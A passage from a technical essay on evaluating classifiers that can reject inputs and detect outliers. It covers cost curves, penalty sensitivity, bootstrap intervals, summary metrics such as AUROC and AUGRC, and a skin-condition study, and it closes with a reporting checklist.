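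The curves could realistically cross. When Guha Roy and colleagues used the HOD loss instead of a reject bucket on networks pretrained with SimCLR, AUROC rose from 75.2% to 77.2%, but inlier accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.0%. The HOD version would start with about 63 more errors on the 1,192 test inliers, but would reject fewer inliers on average as the threshold becomes stricter. Accuracy also fell with two of the other three kinds of pretraining. The researchers suggest that accuracy may have fallen because they saved each model when its AUROC was highest, which was not when its accuracy was highest. They drew cost curves only for the two ensembles, so the paper doesn't show whether these single models' curves cross.

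### The skin-condition study at a different outlier share

Guha Roy and colleagues report that the diverse ensemble's cost was lowest at an outlier recall of 0.92. Rare conditions made up 44% of the cases in their test set, compared with roughly 20% in the tele-dermatology data. The figures below show how the lower share would change the two ends of the curve. We calculated them from the published counts, penalties and inlier accuracy, and they are not results from the paper.

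If the ensemble rejected every test case, each of the 1,192 inliers would incur a cost of 0.5, for an average of 0.280 over all 2,129 cases. If it accepted every case, it would misclassify 23.7% of the inliers, about 282 patients, and miss all 937 outliers, for an average cost of 0.573. With 20% outliers, rejecting everything would have an average cost of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.400, and accepting everything would have an average cost of 0.8 × 0.237 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.390.

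| | 44% outliers (test set) | 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept everything** | 0.573 | **0.390** |
| **Reject everything** | **0.280** | 0.400 |
| **Reject 92% of cases at random** | 0.303 | 0.399 |

On the test set, then, rejecting everything costs less than half as much as accepting everything. Even a useless score would produce a curve that falls steeply from left to right, so a steep fall is not evidence of a good detector. At an outlier share of 20%, the two policies cost almost the same, and accepting everything costs slightly less. The order reverses at a share of about 21%, where the extra errors from accepting inliers and outliers balance the penalties for rejecting inliers, so the uncertainty in "roughly 20%" is enough to change which policy costs less. In the study's full dataset, before the split, the share was about 22%, and rejecting everything costs 0.392, compared with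 0.403 for accepting everything.

The reported optimum of 0.92 therefore depends on the test mix as well as the ensemble. With a smaller share of outliers, such as 20%, the best recall would be 0.92 or lower, because catching more of them wasn't worth the extra inlier penalties even when they made up 44% of the cases. How much lower, if at all, depends on the inlier penalties at lower recalls, which the paper gives only as part of a plotted curve.

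A recall of 0.92 would still be a reasonable setting for a clinic with 20% outliers, even if it isn't the best one. Since 0.92 was the lowest point on the test curve, its cost there was at most 0.280, the cost of rejecting everything. The ensemble missed about 75 outliers at that point, which leaves an average penalty of at most 0.437 per inlier. Reweighted to 20% outliers, the cost is at most

0.8 × 0.437 + 0.2 × 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.366,

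which is lower than for either of the trivial policies.

The diverse ensemble had a lower cost than the baseline ensemble at every recall on the test set. With the same penalties, it would therefore also have a lower cost at every recall if 20% of cases were outliers, or any other share below 100%. Its lowest cost is also below the baseline's at every such share. If a clinic's common and rare cases resemble those in the test, it can use the study to choose between the two systems without knowing how many of its patients have rare conditions, but it can't use the study to decide how strict the system should be.

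### Choosing the threshold on separate data

The lowest point on a test curve also slightly understates the cost to expect on new data. The curve has hundreds of points, each a little too high or too low by chance, and picking the lowest one favours points that are too low. Gupta's finer search for an IT-ticket threshold had this problem.

Li and colleagues' DS-F1 score is higher when a system accepts many correctly classified inliers and few mistakes. They take the highest value over all pairs of thresholds on the evaluation data and describe it as the best achievable performance. This can be useful for comparing methods, but an operator has to set the thresholds before seeing new inputs and should expect somewhat worse performance.

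The usual remedy is to pick the threshold on one set of labelled data, fix it, and calculate its cost once on another set. The validation set would be the natural choice for picking the skin-condition classifier's threshold, but the researchers had already used it to pick the five members of the diverse ensemble, so the scores may separate its cases better than new ones. A third set, used only for the threshold, would avoid this.

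An evaluation should also fix the threshold, since an operator can't set the recall directly. The validation and test sets contain different rare conditions, so a threshold that catches 92% of the outliers in the validation set might catch 88% or 95% in the test set. A fair report gives the recall that the fixed threshold reached on the test set.

Some operators have no labelled outliers. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) describes a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified inliers, and notes that an operator could find it on labelled inliers before deployment. This limits needless rejections, but the operator won't know the outlier recall, or the second part of the cost, until some outliers arrive and someone labels them.

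### How certain the curve is

A test set is a sample, so the curve would look a little different with another 1,000 photographs. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the test set. For system A, we draw 800 inliers at random from the 800 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. We do the same with the 200 outliers, which keeps the outlier share at 20%. We then calculate the cost for this new set and repeat the process a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

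With fixed thresholds, system A's intervals would be approximately:

| | Cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold with recall 0.8** | 0.210 | 0.189 to 0.231 |
| **Threshold with recall 0.9** | 0.235 | 0.216 to 0.254 |
| **Difference between the two** | 0.025 | 0.011 to 0.039 |

The first two intervals overlap, but if we calculate both costs on each resampled set and record the difference, the interval for the difference excludes zero. Most photographs get the same treatment at both thresholds, so an unusually difficult sample raises both costs together and has less effect on the difference. Comparisons of two systems should likewise always use the same resampled inputs for both.

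The resampling should also account for how the photographs are grouped. The 937 outliers in the dermatology test come from only 65 conditions, and photographs of the same condition tend to resemble one another. Resampling whole conditions is therefore better for estimating how the classifier would do on other rare conditions, and it will usually give a wider interval. Intervals matter most for small groups. The test set had only 28 inliers and 18 outliers with the darkest skin types. The diverse ensemble's AUROC on this group was 94.3%, against 77.3% for the baseline, but Guha Roy and colleagues caution that the sample is too small for confident conclusions. With 18 outliers, a single photograph changes the recall by 5.6 percentage points.

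Training adds another source of variation. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) plots cost against coverage, the share of inputs accepted, on five datasets, with 95% bands from ten training runs that differ only in their random starting points. On a dataset of iNaturalist photographs, the model trained to weight costly examples more heavily had a higher cost than the standard model throughout, and the bands did not overlap at high coverage. Such bands show whether a training method is reliably better, but not how much the result depends on which inputs were in the test set, so a thorough comparison also needs intervals that measure that dependence. Guha Roy and colleagues trained each single model five times and report the spread in AUROC, but they mention no intervals for the cost curves.

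### Drawing the trivial policies

Every plot should also show the cost of accepting everything and the cost of rejecting everything, as two horizontal lines. The lines take a few seconds to calculate and need redrawing whenever the penalties or the outlier share change.

Suppose an operator tunes system A on a benchmark where half of the inputs are outliers. Of the five recalls, 0.9 then has the lowest cost, 0.184, compared with 0.250 for rejecting everything. The operator keeps that threshold and uses the system on a website where only 5% of the photographs show unlisted species. The cost there is 0.260 per photograph, compared with 0.240 for accepting everything. Switching the reject option off would therefore reduce the cost, and moving the threshold to a recall of 0.5 would reduce it further, to 0.203.

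## Comparing systems when the penalties are uncertain

Any cost comparison is open to the objection that its penalties are made up. Guha Roy and Ren call theirs simplifications, and Gupta chose his for illustration. An analyst can answer the objection by repeating the comparison with many penalties, by replacing the penalties with limits such as "miss at most 20% of outliers", or by using a standard score that needs neither penalties nor limits.

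### Varying the penalties

Systems A and B, the two invented systems whose trust curves cross, show what happens when the penalties vary. Suppose an accepted error and a missed outlier each cost 1, and we don't know ε₁, the penalty for a rejected inlier. At a recall of 0.8, A has 70 accepted errors, 40 missed outliers and 200 rejected inliers, so its total cost for 1,000 inputs is 110 + 200ε₁. Every other threshold gives a similar straight line. For each value of ε₁, we can pick the best of the five recalls for each system:

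| ε₁ | A's lowest total cost | B's lowest total cost | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 80 (reject everything) | 80 (reject everything) | Tie |
| **0.25** | 150 (recall 0.9) | 170 (recall 0.9) | A |
| **0.5** | 210 (recall 0.8) | 240 (recall 0.8) | A |
| **0.75** | 260 (recall 0.8) | 261 (recall 0.5) | A, barely |
| **1** | 290 (recall 0.5) | 276 (recall 0.5) | B |
| **1.5** | 330 (recall 0.5) | 306 (recall 0.5) | B |
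| **2.5** | 360 (accept everything) | 360 (accept everything) | Tie |

A's cost, 110 + 200ε₁, equals B's cost at a recall of 0.5, 216 + 60ε₁, when ε₁ ≈ 0.76. A is better when ε₁ is between about 0.14 and 0.76, and B is better from there up to 2.4. A is therefore the right choice for anyone who thinks an accepted error is as bad as 1.3 to 7 needless rejections. A clinic that can't decide between two and five can choose A in either case.

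The penalty for a missed outlier, ε₂, may be just as uncertain. This table varies both and gives the better system's advantage in total cost per 1,000 inputs:

| | ε₂ = 0.5 | ε₂ = 1 | ε₂ = 3 | ε₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ε₁ = 0.1** | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| **ε₁ = 0.25** | A by 20 | A by 20 | A by 10 | Tie |
| **ε₁ = 0.5** | A by 6 | A by 30 | A by 35 | Tie |
| **ε₁ = 1** | B by 14 | B by 14 | A by 50 | A by 65 |

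Wherever the two systems tie, both do best by rejecting everything. B is better only if a needless rejection is about as bad as an accepted error and a missed outlier is not much worse. An uncertain outlier share doesn't require a third table, because when ε₃ is 0, tripling the odds that an input is an outlier has the same effect on the choice as tripling ε₂.

One system is at least as good as another whatever the penalties if, for every threshold of the other system, it has a threshold with no more accepted errors, no more rejected inliers and no more missed outliers. This assumes that missing an outlier costs at least as much as rejecting one. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because at a recall of 0.5, A makes fewer errors and B rejects fewer inliers.

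The cost curves for the skin-condition systems use ε₁ = 0.5, but part of their result holds for other values. At a given outlier recall, the diverse ensemble's lead over the baseline is the number of errors it avoids plus ε₁ times the number of inlier rejections it avoids. Wherever the ensemble rejects fewer inliers than the baseline, as it did on average, a higher ε₁ widens the lead. A lower ε₁ could shrink or reverse it, because some of the extra inliers the ensemble accepts will be misclassified.

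The choice of penalty range still matters, because an analyst who stops the first table at 0.7 would never see B win. The range should come from the people affected by the errors. If dermatologists and patients disagree on the penalty for a needless referral, their answers can set the ends of the range. The results also become hard to read with more than two uncertain penalties, for example when some confusions between conditions are worse than others.

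### Cost curves and decision curves

For problems with two classes and no reject option, a standard plot shows every combination of penalties and class shares at once. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, combine the two into a single number between 0 and 1. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positives and negatives, C₊ is the cost of missing a positive and C₋ is the cost of a false alarm, then the horizontal axis is

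x = p₊C₊ / (p₊C₊ + p₋C₋).

The vertical axis is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting everything wrong. A classifier with miss rate FN and false alarm rate FP has a normalised cost of FN · x + FP · (1 − x), which is a straight line from FP on the left to FN on the right.

At its original threshold, the species classifier misses 20% of outliers and rejects 25% of inliers, so its line runs from 0.25 at x = 0 to 0.20 at x = 1. If outliers make up 20% of inputs, a miss costs 1 and a needless rejection costs 0.5, then x = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3 and the normalised cost is about 0.233. Each threshold has its own line, and the lowest line at each value of x forms the cost curve.

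Drummond and Holte compare two simple classifiers on a set of Japanese credit applications. Their lines cross at x = 0.445, and a different classifier is better on each side. Approved applications make up 44.5% of that dataset, so comparing error rates on the data as collected would show a tie, even though each classifier is better for some lenders.

The plot also shows where a classifier is worth using. Always answering "negative" gives a diagonal line from 0 up to 1, and always answering "positive" gives the opposite diagonal. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated part of an earlier study of cost-sensitive methods, which had tested cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. On a dataset of sonar signals, classifiers trained by duplicating examples of one class beat both diagonals only for x between 0.28 and 0.75. The ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 fell outside that range, where the best policy was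 to give every input the same answer, which is easy to miss in the usual tables of results.

The area under a cost curve is the average normalised cost if every value of x is equally likely. An expert who considers some values more likely can weight them accordingly. But the normalised cost is relative, so the curve can't show how much money or harm is at stake.

When the two classes are "inlier" and "outlier", this plot leaves out accepted errors on inliers. A reject option adds at least one more penalty and hence another dimension. Friedel's *On Abstaining Classifiers* (2005) uses three-dimensional surfaces to extend cost curves to classifiers that can abstain between two known classes. One version covers uncertain costs and class shares, and the other fixes the class shares. Hendrickx and colleagues also list a paper called *Cost Curves for Abstaining Classifiers*. Because both of Friedel's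 classes are known, the surfaces include no penalty for missed outliers. The table of ε₁ against ε₂ above is a coarse version of the surface needed.

Friedel also proves that if the two kinds of error cost C₁ and C₂, abstaining can't help when it costs more than C₁C₂/(C₁ + C₂). This limit is 0.5 when both errors cost 1, matching the value given earlier for equally costly errors, and 0.9 when they cost 9 and 1. It equals the expected cost of guessing when both guesses have the same expected cost, which is the hardest possible case. An analyst can leave any abstention penalty above the limit out of the range.

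Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 for medical prediction models. Suppose a doctor would order a biopsy if the chance of cancer were at least 10%. She is accepting nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so each unnecessary biopsy offsets one-ninth of the benefit of a cancer found. If t is her threshold probability and n the number of patients, the net benefit of a model is

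(true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t).

The decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold probability t, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Doctors may find a threshold probability easier to discuss than a penalty, since they already decide whether to treat patients.

The standard version has only two actions, treating and not treating. To adapt it to outlier detection, we can count rejection as the treatment and outliers as the patients who need it. With ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 1, t/(1 − t) is 0.5. At a recall of 0.8, system A catches 160 outliers and rejects 200 inliers, for a net benefit of 0.160 − 0.200 × 0.5 = 0.060. This omits the 90 errors that A avoids by rejecting inliers it would have misclassified. Adding them raises the net benefit to 0.150, which equals the cost of accepting everything (0.360) minus A's cost (0.210).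 A complete decision curve for a reject option would therefore show the same comparison as a plot of costs, except that higher values would be better.

### Replacing penalties with limits

An operator who can't set a penalty for rejection may still be able to say how much rejection is tolerable. In *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers Using ROC Analysis*, Pietraszek (2005) described the usual penalty-based approach for binary classifiers and two alternatives that don't need a rejection penalty. The operator can cap the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains, or require a certain improvement and have the classifier abstain as little as possible while achieving it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rule for both alternatives when the distribution of inputs and classes is known.

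Franc and colleagues extended the idea to outliers by having the operator minimise selective risk within limits on accepted inliers and accepted outliers. If the outlier share π is known, the operator can replace the limit on outliers with a minimum precision, where precision is the share of accepted inputs that are inliers. The species classifier accepts 600 inliers and 40 outliers, so its precision is 93.75%. With the same acceptance rates but equal numbers of inliers and outliers, its precision would be 78.9%.

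Limits make sense when they describe a real constraint. If a clinic's dermatologists can review only 40% of cases, rejecting more would create a backlog whatever the penalties are. But such a constraint applies to all rejections, whereas Franc and colleagues' limit on acceptance covers only inliers. A system that accepts 75% of inliers and rejects 80% of outliers sends 36% of cases to the dermatologists if outliers make up 20% of the total, and 49% if they make up 44%.

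In other cases, setting limits instead of penalties mostly makes the value judgement harder to see. Under Franc and colleagues' limits, the best system accepts an input when r(x) + μg(x) ≤ λ, where μ and λ depend on the limits and the data. The rule for known penalties has the same form, with ε₁ in place of λ and (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) in place of μ. We can therefore use the limits to work out the penalties they imply.

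Suppose a clinic's limits lead to λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, and 20% of its patients have rare conditions. The clinic then acts as if a needless rejection were 0.3 times as bad as an accepted error, and as if the penalty for missing a rare condition were 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2 higher than the penalty for rejecting it. If a second clinic adopts the same limits but only 5% of its patients have rare conditions, the rule stays the same and the implied gap rises to 0.5 × 0.95/0.05 = 9.5. The second clinic therefore treats a missed rare condition as nearly five times as serious as the first clinic does, although nobody there decided that it should.

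A limit also turns a gradual difference into a pass or a fail. If the operator wants to accept at least 75% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers, system A just qualifies. B accepts only 70% of inliers at that point, so Franc and colleagues' measure would mark it as unable to meet the target and give it no score. Yet B has the lower cost if all three penalties are 1. These limits favour A as strongly as setting ε₁ to 0.5 does, but readers can't tell from the result which assumption about rejections would reverse it.

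Another way to avoid assigning numerical penalties is to rank the mistakes. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested language models on scientific claims. They assume that affirming an unsupported claim is worse than refuting a supported one, and that abstaining carries no penalty. Abstaining on every claim would then give the lowest total penalty, so the researchers judge the models by their error rate at each level of coverage. Whoever picks the coverage also decides how many abstentions to accept for each error avoided.

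### Scores without stated penalties

Most papers on outlier detection use neither penalties nor limits chosen for a particular use. They report one or more of these scores:

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | Share of inliers accepted, averaged over all levels of outlier recall | Accepted errors |
| **AUPR** (area under the precision–recall curve, outliers positive) | Share of outliers among rejected inputs, averaged over all levels of outlier recall | Accepted errors |
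| **False positive rate at 95%** | Share of outliers accepted when the system accepts 95% of inliers, or share of inliers rejected when it rejects 95% of outliers | Accepted errors and all other thresholds |
| **OSCR** (open-set classification rate) | Accuracy on accepted inliers, averaged over all shares of outliers accepted | Rejected inliers |
| **AURC** (area under the risk–coverage curve) | Selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage | Outliers |
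| **AUGRC** (generalised version of AURC) | Accepted errors as a share of all inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage | Outliers |
| **AUTC** (area under the threshold curve) | Share of inliers rejected and share of outliers accepted, averaged over all threshold values from 0 to 1 | Accepted errors |

The definition of OSCR here is the one Franc and colleagues use. The version that Dhamija, Günther and Boult proposed in 2018 divides the number of correct predictions by the number of all inliers, including rejected ones, so a needless rejection does lower the score. Readers comparing OSCR figures from two papers should check which version each one uses.

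All of these scores weight some mistakes more than others, because they average over thresholds. Suppose a test has 1,000 inliers and no outliers, and we sort them from the most to the least confident prediction. An error in 10th place raises AURC nearly seven times as much as an error in 500th place, because AURC divides by the number of accepted inputs, which is still small when the 10th is accepted. In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC, which divides by the total number of inputs instead. The error in 10th place then counts about twice as much as the one in 500th.

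If every error has a penalty of 1, ranking systems by AUGRC is the same as ranking them by expected cost for an operator who picks the coverage at random. The rejection penalty doesn't affect this ranking because, averaged over all levels of coverage, it comes to ε₁/2 for every system. Real operators don't pick the coverage at random, and in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) object to counting levels of coverage that nobody would use.

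They propose averaging only over coverages above the model's own accuracy. If a model is right 84% of the time, a perfect ranking would remove every error by rejecting 16% of the inputs, so lower coverages matter less. This change can remove a large difference between models. On the ImageNet photographs, the models ViT and ConvNext both have an accuracy of about 83%. The excess area under the full curve, compared with a perfect ranking, is 0.0253 for ViT and 0.0421 for ConvNext. Over the upper range, the figures are 0.0065 and 0.0064. ViT's apparent advantage came almost entirely from coverages at which it would reject more than a sixth of the photographs.

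Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed AUTC for a different reason: AUROC does not measure how far apart the inlier and outlier scores are. Two detectors that separate inliers from outliers perfectly both have an AUROC of 100%, even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups of scores and the other leaves hardly any. The operator of the second has to set the threshold very precisely. In one of the paper's simulated examples, the detector with the higher AUROC (99.0% against 98.5%) has the worse AUTC (27.1% against 20.9%, where lower is better).

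AUTC depends only on the average inlier and outlier scores. It is the mean of two areas. The area under the curve of rejected inliers equals the average inlier score, and the area under the curve of missed outliers equals 1 minus the average outlier score. If inliers average 0.2 and outliers 0.7, AUTC is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. Squaring every score would change AUTC, but an operator who also squared the threshold would make the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and note that AUTC gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. They suggest changing the weights when one kind is more serious.

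### Conflicting rankings

Franc and colleagues' artificial example, with three overlapping classes and a tight cluster of outliers, shows how far the scores can disagree. Because they know the exact distributions, they can compare ideal versions of four methods. The limits are to accept at least 70% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers:

| Method | Selective risk within the limits | AUROC | OSCR |
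|---|---|---|---|
| **Best outlier detector** | 0.157 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| **Fixed mixture of the two scores** | 0.143 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| **Best detector of classification errors** | Can't meet the limits | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| **Two scores with adjustable weights** | 0.133 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

AUROC ranks the best outlier detector above the fixed mixture, although that detector makes more errors on accepted inliers. OSCR ranks the best detector of classification errors above both, although that detector can't meet the limits at any threshold. All four methods use the same classifier, so accuracy on inliers can't distinguish them.

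The two-score method also had a selective risk of 0.129 when the researchers replaced the limit on outliers with a minimum precision of 90%. This reflects a slightly looser limit, not an advantage of precision itself. When outliers make up 25% of the data and the system accepts 70% of inliers, a precision of 90% allows it to accept 23.3% of outliers instead of 20%.

The ranking also changes with real images. Franc and colleagues tested six existing methods on a classifier of CIFAR-10, the small pictures of animals and vehicles, with three sets of outliers. These are some of the results with CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers. The limits were to accept at least 80% of inliers and at most 21% of outliers:

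| Method | AUROC | OSCR | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence score (MSP)** | 0.871 | 0.977 | 0.68% |
| **ODIN** | 0.851 | 0.975 | 1.00% |
| **KNN (distance to training examples)** | 0.896 | 0.974 | 0.67% |
| **VIM (features and outputs combined)** | 0.872 | 0.972 | 1.23% |
| **KNN with confidence** | 0.896 | 0.977 | 0.65% |
| **VIM with confidence** | 0.879 | 0.977 | 0.68% |

Among the six existing methods, ODIN ranked second by OSCR but last by AUROC, while VIM ranked last by OSCR but second by AUROC. KNN had the highest AUROC with all three sets of outliers, and the plain confidence score had or tied for the highest OSCR.

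The evidence for the two-score method is weaker here than in the artificial example. KNN with confidence made about one fewer error per 10,000 accepted pictures than KNN alone. VIM with confidence had a lower AUROC than KNN alone and the same selective risk as confidence alone, although Franc and colleagues write that their two combinations outperform the other methods in all metrics. They also pick the settings and report the risk on the same labelled examples, which slightly favours methods with more settings to adjust.

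The limits had little effect on the results. For each set of outliers, the researchers set the maximum share of accepted outliers to the highest share among the methods they compared, so every method could meet it. The selective risk therefore hardly changed when they swapped one set of outliers for another. For the plain confidence score, it was 0.676% in all three cases. In this test, the measure was close to an ordinary error rate at 80% coverage, and catching far more outliers than required did not improve a method's score. A limit based on what a user could tolerate would have been stricter for some methods and more informative.

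### Accuracy as a hidden penalty

In *On the Value of ML Models*, Casati, Noël and Yang (2021) reported that in nearly all the company workflows they know of, software acts on a prediction only if the model is confident enough, and otherwise falls back on a default, such as asking a person. They argued that choosing models by accuracy overlooks this. Businesses often choose that way because accuracy seems to need no assumptions about costs.

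Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed and tested this argument in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1 point, a rejection 0 and a wrong prediction −k. Accuracy gives 1 point for a correct prediction and 0 for anything else, so it sets k to 0, which they consider probably one of the worst choices. Relative to a correct prediction, the penalty is 1 for a rejection and 1 + k for an error. With k = 0 the two penalties are equal, so there is never a reason to reject. The skin-condition penalties correspond to k = 1.

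The most accurate model can then have negative value, which means that the business would do better to send everything to a person. Suppose model X is right on 90% of customer requests but equally confident about all of them, so it has to accept all or none. Model Y is right on only 85%, but it can pick out 60% of the requests on which it is right 98% of the time. If a wrong prediction costs as much as ten correct ones earn, the values per request are

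X: 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

Y: 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.02 × 10) = 0.468.

Accuracy favours X, which is worse than having no model. Sayin and colleagues report that common metrics can lead to this mistake, and that metrics with different penalties for different errors are also unsuitable if they omit the reject option. They also found that complex models with poorly calibrated confidence can do worse than much older, simpler models that are easier to calibrate. Standard metrics became even less reliable when inputs differed from the training data.

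These results support assigning a penalty to rejection, but they don't establish how large it should be. Casati and colleagues add that a model can become more valuable without any change in its accuracy or calibration if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini's confidence did not separate them on the IT tickets after recalibration.

### Current practice and recent criticism

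Researchers still mostly report AUROC. According to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), it is the standard metric on the leaderboard of OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests for outlier detection. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, mainly uses AUROC but also reports AUPR and the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) reports the same three metrics and accuracy on inliers as separate figures. Such a table can show that one method detects outliers better and another classifies inliers better, but not which combination makes fewer or less serious mistakes in use.

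Papers also still disagree about which class is positive, a confusion that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues described in 2023. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines the false positive rate at 95% as the share of inliers that a detector flags as outliers, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it as the share of outliers that a detector accepts. Both papers are about detecting outliers in graphs (networks of connected items), so readers may well compare their figures.

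*What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when outliers are rare, and recommends AUPR instead. Suppose a detector catches 80% of outliers and rejects 10% of inliers. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, it rejects 80 outliers and 990 inliers, so only about 7% of its rejections are outliers. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it is the same at any outlier share. AUPR changes with the share, so a figure from a test with many outliers doesn't apply to a site with few. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* deals with this by reporting AUPR separately for each share.

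Other critics point to outcomes that the usual scores omit. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examines systems that locate objects in images by drawing boxes around them. If the system draws no box around an unknown object, there is nothing to score, so AUROC and the false positive rate don't capture the miss. The paper questions whether these two measures are enough for safety-critical uses, and adopts measures from a neighbouring field that count overlooked objects.

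*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests how well detectors identify anomalies while a program controls a simulated system over time. It measures AUROC, the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold, and the delay before an alarm. The best detector often differs by measure, and the paper concludes that choosing one requires deliberately deciding which measure matters most. Setting a penalty for each false alarm and each second of delay would be one way to make that decision explicit.

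### A reporting checklist

A cost comparison is much easier to judge, and to redo with other penalties, if the report includes the following:

- the number of correct predictions, accepted errors, rejected inliers, missed outliers and correctly rejected outliers for each system, at several thresholds
- the penalties, the reasons for them, and whether the analyst fixed them before seeing the results
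- the outlier share in the test and the share expected in use
- the cost of accepting everything and of rejecting everything
- the range of penalties over which the preferred system stays the same, and the values at which the choice switches
- the origin of any limits, such as staffing or regulation, and the penalties they imply
- whether "positive" means inlier or outlier, and the exact definition of any summary score
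- the data used to choose each threshold, and the results with that same threshold on every set of outliers
- a confidence interval for the difference in cost between the systems

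## What a small penalty table leaves out of real use

A penalty table assigns the same penalty to every mistake of one kind, regardless of which patient it affects or what happens afterwards. Some of these simplifications make little difference when comparing two systems, but others can change which one ranks higher.

### Severity within a cell

Dermatologists sorted the 65 outlier conditions in the skin-condition test by the worst that could happen without treatment. According to Guha Roy and colleagues, 64 of the 937 outlier cases were high-risk (possible death or permanent impairment), 296 were medium-risk and 577 were low-risk.

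At the outlier recall of 0.92, where its cost was lowest, the diverse ensemble missed about 75 outliers. They add 75 to the total cost whether they include all 64 high-risk cases or none. Suppose we instead set the penalty at 10 for a missed high-risk case, 3 for a medium-risk one and 1 for a low-risk one:

| The 75 missed outliers | Cost with one penalty | Cost with three penalties |
|---|---|---|
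| **All low-risk** | 75 | 75 |
| **5 high-risk, 24 medium-risk, 46 low-risk** | 75 | 168 |
| **64 high-risk, 11 low-risk** | 75 | 651 |

The middle row divides the misses among the groups in proportion to their size. The ensemble probably missed fewer high-risk cases than this row gives, because its AUROC was higher for high-risk outliers (89.2%) than for all outliers (83.0%). But AUROC averages over every threshold, so we can't use it to work out how many high-risk cases the ensemble missed at a recall of 0.92. Detection also didn't improve steadily with severity, since AUROC was slightly lower for medium-risk outliers (81.4%) than for low-risk ones (83.3%).

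The dangerous cases make up only 7% of the outliers, so a failure on them would barely show in the overall AUROC. If the ensemble had done no better than guessing on them, its overall AUROC would have fallen by about 2.7 points to 80.3%, still well above the baseline's 76.4%.

Separate penalties also change the comparison between systems with equal recall. A single penalty for missed outliers cancels out in that comparison because both systems miss the same number. With three penalties, a system with the misses in the top row has a cost 93 lower than a system with the misses in the middle row.

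Three penalties are still crude. The risk groups reflect the worst case, so urticaria (hives) counts as high-risk because it carries a small chance of death. A penalty of 10 for every missed case would overstate the likely harm.

### A cost for each input

An evaluator can go further and give every input its own cost. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* describes three ways to do this when there are two classes:

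- **Votes.** Several people label each input, and the cost of a mistake is the size of ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)). If ten people agree that a comment is toxic, a mistake costs about 2.4. If they split six to four, it costs about 0.34, or one-seventh as much.
- **Distance from a cut-off.** If high blood pressure starts at 130, a mistake about a patient with a reading of 170 costs 40, and a mistake about one with 132 costs 2.
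- **A confidence rating.** One person or model rates each input on a scale, and the cost is the distance from the midpoint.

The paper applies these methods to four real datasets and adds an artificial one, where a formula sets the costs. The cost-weighted error is the total cost of the mistakes divided by the cost of getting everything wrong:

| Dataset | Question | Source of costs | Error rate | Cost-weighted error |
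|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jigsaw** | Is this comment toxic? | Votes | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| **Turkey** | Is this bird injured? | Votes | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| **NHANES** | Does this person have high blood pressure? | Distance from 130 | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| **iNaturalist** | Is this plant wild? | Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| **Artificial** | Which of two classes? | Formula | 4.6% | 0.5% |

The cost-weighted error is lower in every row because the classifiers made more of their mistakes on borderline inputs. But the costs hardly changed how the methods ranked. Rankings by cost-weighted error and by error rate correlated at about 0.95 to 0.98.

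Giving costly examples more weight in training had mixed results. It reduced the cost-weighted error on the turkey photographs from 4.2% to 3.6% and made little difference on the comments and the health data. On the plant photographs, it raised the error from 10.4% to 11.1% when only the network's final layer was trained, but lowered it from 9.3% to 8.8% when the whole network was trained.

Focal loss, which concentrates training on examples the classifier finds hard, did far worse. At its two stronger settings, the cost-weighted error on the real datasets was 82% to 97%, while random guessing would give about 50%. The paper's explanation is that focal loss neglects clear-cut examples, where this scheme penalizes errors more heavily.

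But a case can be serious even when doctors disagree about it. They may disagree about a mole because it is an early melanoma, and the voting method would then assign a low penalty to a dangerous mistake. A low penalty for errors also makes predicting look better than rejecting, so a system that followed these penalties might diagnose the mole instead of referring the patient.

The paper warns that low agreement can reflect bias, for example when few annotators belong to the group a comment concerns, and recommends checking for this. It also found that a language model's ratings were a weak substitute for votes, since costs based on the two had a correlation of 0.09 for a sample of the comments and 0.25 for the turkeys. None of the five datasets covers missed outliers, so an evaluator would still need severity groups for those.

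### When rejections pile up

The penalty for a rejected inlier is a fixed number, but a patient's wait depends on how many other cases the system rejects. Suppose a dermatologist can review 80 referrals a day, and the clinic brings in extra staff on Saturday to clear any backlog. Each review carries a penalty of 0.3, and each night a patient waits adds 0.2.

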